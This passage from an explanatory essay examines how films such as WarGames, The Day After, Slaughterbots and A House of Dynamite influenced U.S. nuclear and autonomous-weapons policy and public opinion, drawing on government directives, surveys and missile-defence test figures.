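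The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), is about protecting information. In it, Reagan warned that foreign states, terrorists and criminals could break into government computers and communications. He made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the national manager for securing government systems, with power to set minimum standards. The released text, which is missing at least one paragraph, contains no reference to any film or to nuclear launch.

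NSDD-145 replaced a 1977 directive on protecting communications, and its drafting papers help to show how much was new. A CIA routing note of 7 September 1983 accompanies an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had set up a working group to rewrite the old directive, and the group first met on 29 August to look at an NSA draft. The note's author thought that adding computers "significantly changes the scope" of the directive, and that the role it gave the NSA was controversial.

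These dates are consistent with Kaplan's account. The group met less than three months after Reagan's question, and the main addition to the old policy dealt with the subject of the film. But there were other reasons to worry about computers by then. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, known as the 414s, who had broken into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. *Attacks on computers*, a Los Alamos paper, describes several days of congressional hearings on the 414s and others that year, and six House bills on computer crime. GAO also told Congress about an April 1984 report in which a House subcommittee stressed the need to revise federal guidance on information security.

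The NSA had its own reason to want NSDD-145, which gave it more power. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, by the American privacy group EPIC, quotes a memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration. The NSA might have found another occasion to ask for it if Reagan had not watched *WarGames*.

The film's warning also came from an expert. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had described the danger in a 1967 paper, when the Pentagon was about to build the network that led to the internet. The network's chief scientist didn't want to add a security requirement so early. In about 1980, Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked Ware whether a hacker could reach a NORAD computer by telephone. Ware said that the computer was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but that some officers left a connection open so they could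 work from home at weekends.

The sequence of events gives good reason to think that *WarGames* brought an old warning to a president's attention. The film may have led officials to act sooner, or to include computers in a directive that would otherwise have covered only communications. But the sequence doesn't prove that the directive depended on the film. For that, historians would need a document showing that the working group met because of Reagan's question, and neither the 1983 draft nor the CIA note mentions that question.

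Congressional committees also watched clips from *WarGames* while they considered the first federal laws against hacking, which passed in 1984, according to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine. Congress had been studying computer crime for about ten years before that, so the film helped legislators explain a problem they already knew about. The directive kept its original form only until 1987, when Congress limited the NSA to technical help with the security of civilian government computers. Kaplan writes that the wider issue disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years.

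None of this shows that *WarGames* affected who may launch a nuclear weapon. NSDD-145 was meant to keep intruders out of computers, while the film was also a warning against taking crews out of silos. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that officials put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but he gave no example. Weinberg thinks it reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, but he denies that films changed the president's policies on them or on the Soviet Union. As a loyal former aide, Weinberg has reason to play down films' influence on a president who had been an actor. Still, Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield in March 1983, before *WarGames* came out, so his fear of nuclear war was older than the film.

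### What The Day After did to its audience

ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million. The film deals only briefly with how the war starts and mostly shows burns, radiation sickness and hunger.

Reagan saw *The Day After* about a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." Craig (2023), in an article also called *The Day After*, argues that the film made the world safer for a time by contributing to what historians call the "Reagan reversal", his move from about January 1984 towards a more conciliatory line with Moscow. But other events may also have contributed. The Pentagon briefed Reagan on its nuclear war plans in October 1983, and in November a NATO exercise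 called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials. In the same diary entry, Reagan also concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent, which he already believed before seeing the film.

Opinion polls after the broadcast seemed to show that it had changed few people's views on government policy. In a more detailed study, psychologists surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial changes in how much people thought about nuclear war, how likely they considered it, whether they expected or wanted to survive it, and whether they intended to do anything to prevent it.

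These findings are compatible because people who fear nuclear war can support different policies. One frightened viewer might want a freeze on new weapons, while another might want more weapons to deter an attack, as Reagan did.

It's also hard to know how much of the change came from the film. Many of the effects in the psychologists' study appeared across the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched. The weeks of publicity and argument around the broadcast may have mattered as much as the broadcast itself. The news may have too, as Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days later.

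### Killer robots in surveys and on screen

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and news editors often illustrate stories about them with pictures from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. Both sides assume that such references affect the public.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test whether science fiction affects opinions of autonomous weapons, and summarised the results on the website Good Authority. They asked people what they thought of the weapons and which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, which reminded them of science fiction before they gave their opinion. The researchers also tested whether calling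 the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

The label made no significant difference, and neither did the reminder across the whole sample. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger still if they had answered the film questions first, but only among the most devoted viewers, who were a small part of the sample. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. More gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

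In an earlier survey by Carpenter, people also supported a ban just as much when researchers described the weapons in dull language as when they used the label. This is good evidence against the charge of scaremongering. Carpenter concluded that campaign groups were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it", although the name did seem to affect media coverage.

The experiment might have missed a small effect, because with 500 people in each half, a difference of less than about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be chance. The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is a correlation, and it may exist because people who already distrust machines enjoy films about machines that turn on their owners. Being asked about films is also a much weaker stimulus than watching one. The survey could not measure how decades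 of such films have affected everyone, because even people who have never seen *The Terminator* know roughly what a killer robot looks like.

The psychologist Markus Appel reports an experiment in which people who watched a film with a humanlike robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterwards than people who watched a different film. The result suggests that watching a whole film can have effects that a brief reminder doesn't, but understanding an unfamiliar technology is very different from taking a position on a weapons treaty.

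The Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with dangers from technology, made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, to change policy. Campaigners showed it at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. In the film, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and fires an explosive charge into their skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students.

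Unlike Skynet, the drones in *Slaughterbots* do what their users want. They also target people, and the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that do this, so the film is closer to the real dispute. Paul Scharre objected at the time that the scenario assumed governments would mass-produce such drones and nobody would develop a defence. Later events in Ukraine partly support both sides. Small drones have killed many civilians in Kherson, though people were steering them, and the city has hung nets over streets to stop them.

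There is little sign that *Slaughterbots* changed any government's position. Nine years after the screening, the countries in the Geneva talks have agreed only to develop an instrument that may not be binding. The film may have helped campaigners recruit supporters and explain their case, but its effect would be very hard to separate from that of years of lobbying.

### A House of Dynamite and the Pentagon's figures

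In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a single missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago. American interceptors fail to stop it, and the president has a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate without knowing who fired it. The film ends without revealing his decision. No machine has authority to launch, so the danger comes from too little time, poor information and a general pressing for an answer.

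The public argument about the film focused mostly on missile defence. The film's defense secretary complains that $50 billion has bought a "coin toss". The Missile Defense Agency, the part of the Pentagon responsible for the interceptors, disputed this in an internal memo on 16 October 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the memo was meant to prepare the agency's leaders in case the subject came up. TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’* quotes the memo's main claim, that the interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade".

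Two weeks later, Senator Edward Markey (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the film was accurate and the department was misleading the public. He cited an American Physical Society count showing that interceptors had hit their targets in 55% of 20 tests since 1999. He argued that even those tests were too easy because the crews knew what the target would be, faced no realistic decoys, and launched at ideal times.

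Both percentages can be correct, because they cover different periods. But the decade without a miss included only four intercept tests, in 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2023. An interceptor with a 50% chance of success in each test would have a one in 16 chance of hitting in all four. By the method engineers use for software, four successes out of four show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 47%, so the memo's figure can't rule out the film's.

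The film's figure also needs qualifying. If each interceptor had a 50% chance of success and they failed independently, firing four at one missile would give about a 94% chance of at least one hit. But a fault or decoy that defeated one interceptor might defeat all four, which would leave the chance closer to 50%. In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, the physicist Laura Grego (2025) similarly gives the short answer that the film is right and the Pentagon wrong, but says the full answer is more nuanced.

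The episode shows that a film can prompt an agency to defend figures that critics have disputed for years. It is weaker evidence that the film changed anyone's mind, because Markey was a critic of nuclear weapons policy long before he saw it and the Pentagon conceded nothing. The argument also left out the film's main subject, which is whether one person should have to make such a decision in minutes.

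### Whether films point at the wrong danger

Some critics think that stories about killer machines lead people to worry about the wrong things. Ed Finn, whose *New York Times* article prompted Young and Carpenter's summary, called this "a dangerous way to think about A.I.", because stories influence decisions about how such systems should work. In nuclear policy, the worry is that audiences who learn to look for a machine that takes over the launch decision may miss a summary that leaves out one message, or an officer who approves every recommendation on the screen.

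Officials' statements give this criticism some support. On the 2025 panel, Lieutenant General Gebara told people worried about AI "don't be concerned about that", because a human would always decide. General Cotton gave the same reassurance with his promise about WOPR. Both men were answering the fear that the films encourage, but neither answer deals with the possibility that software could mislead the president.

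But people's memory of the films is partly to blame. For most of *WarGames*, the computer can't launch anything. It nearly causes a war by showing NORAD's officers an attack that isn't happening, which is very close to the danger of biased or mistaken advice. Young and Carpenter's survey also suggests that the critics overestimate how much films shape opinion.

The best argument for the films is that some exposed real weaknesses in command while officials were denying them. *Dr. Strangelove* opens with a statement that, according to the US Air Force, its safeguards would prevent such events, and *Fail Safe* ends with a similar one. But a rogue commander like General Ripper in *Dr. Strangelove* would have faced fewer obstacles than the Air Force's statement implied. President Eisenhower had secretly given some commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The journalist Eric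 Schlosser pointed out in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that the Air Force did not fit its bombers and long-range missiles with coded switches against unauthorised use until the early 1970s.

The satire may not have produced the switches, since the Kennedy administration had ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, before *Dr. Strangelove* came out. As with *WarGames*, specialists had identified the weakness first, and a much larger audience then learned about it from the film.

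Ridicule may also have a lasting use. Kahn worried about automatic retaliation because some people had stopped finding it bizarre, and a general who proposes it today has to expect jokes about *Dr. Strangelove*. This makes it harder for a government to gradually adopt such a system without a public argument. But ridicule can also cause people to overlook a serious point, such as Thompson's argument that Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait.
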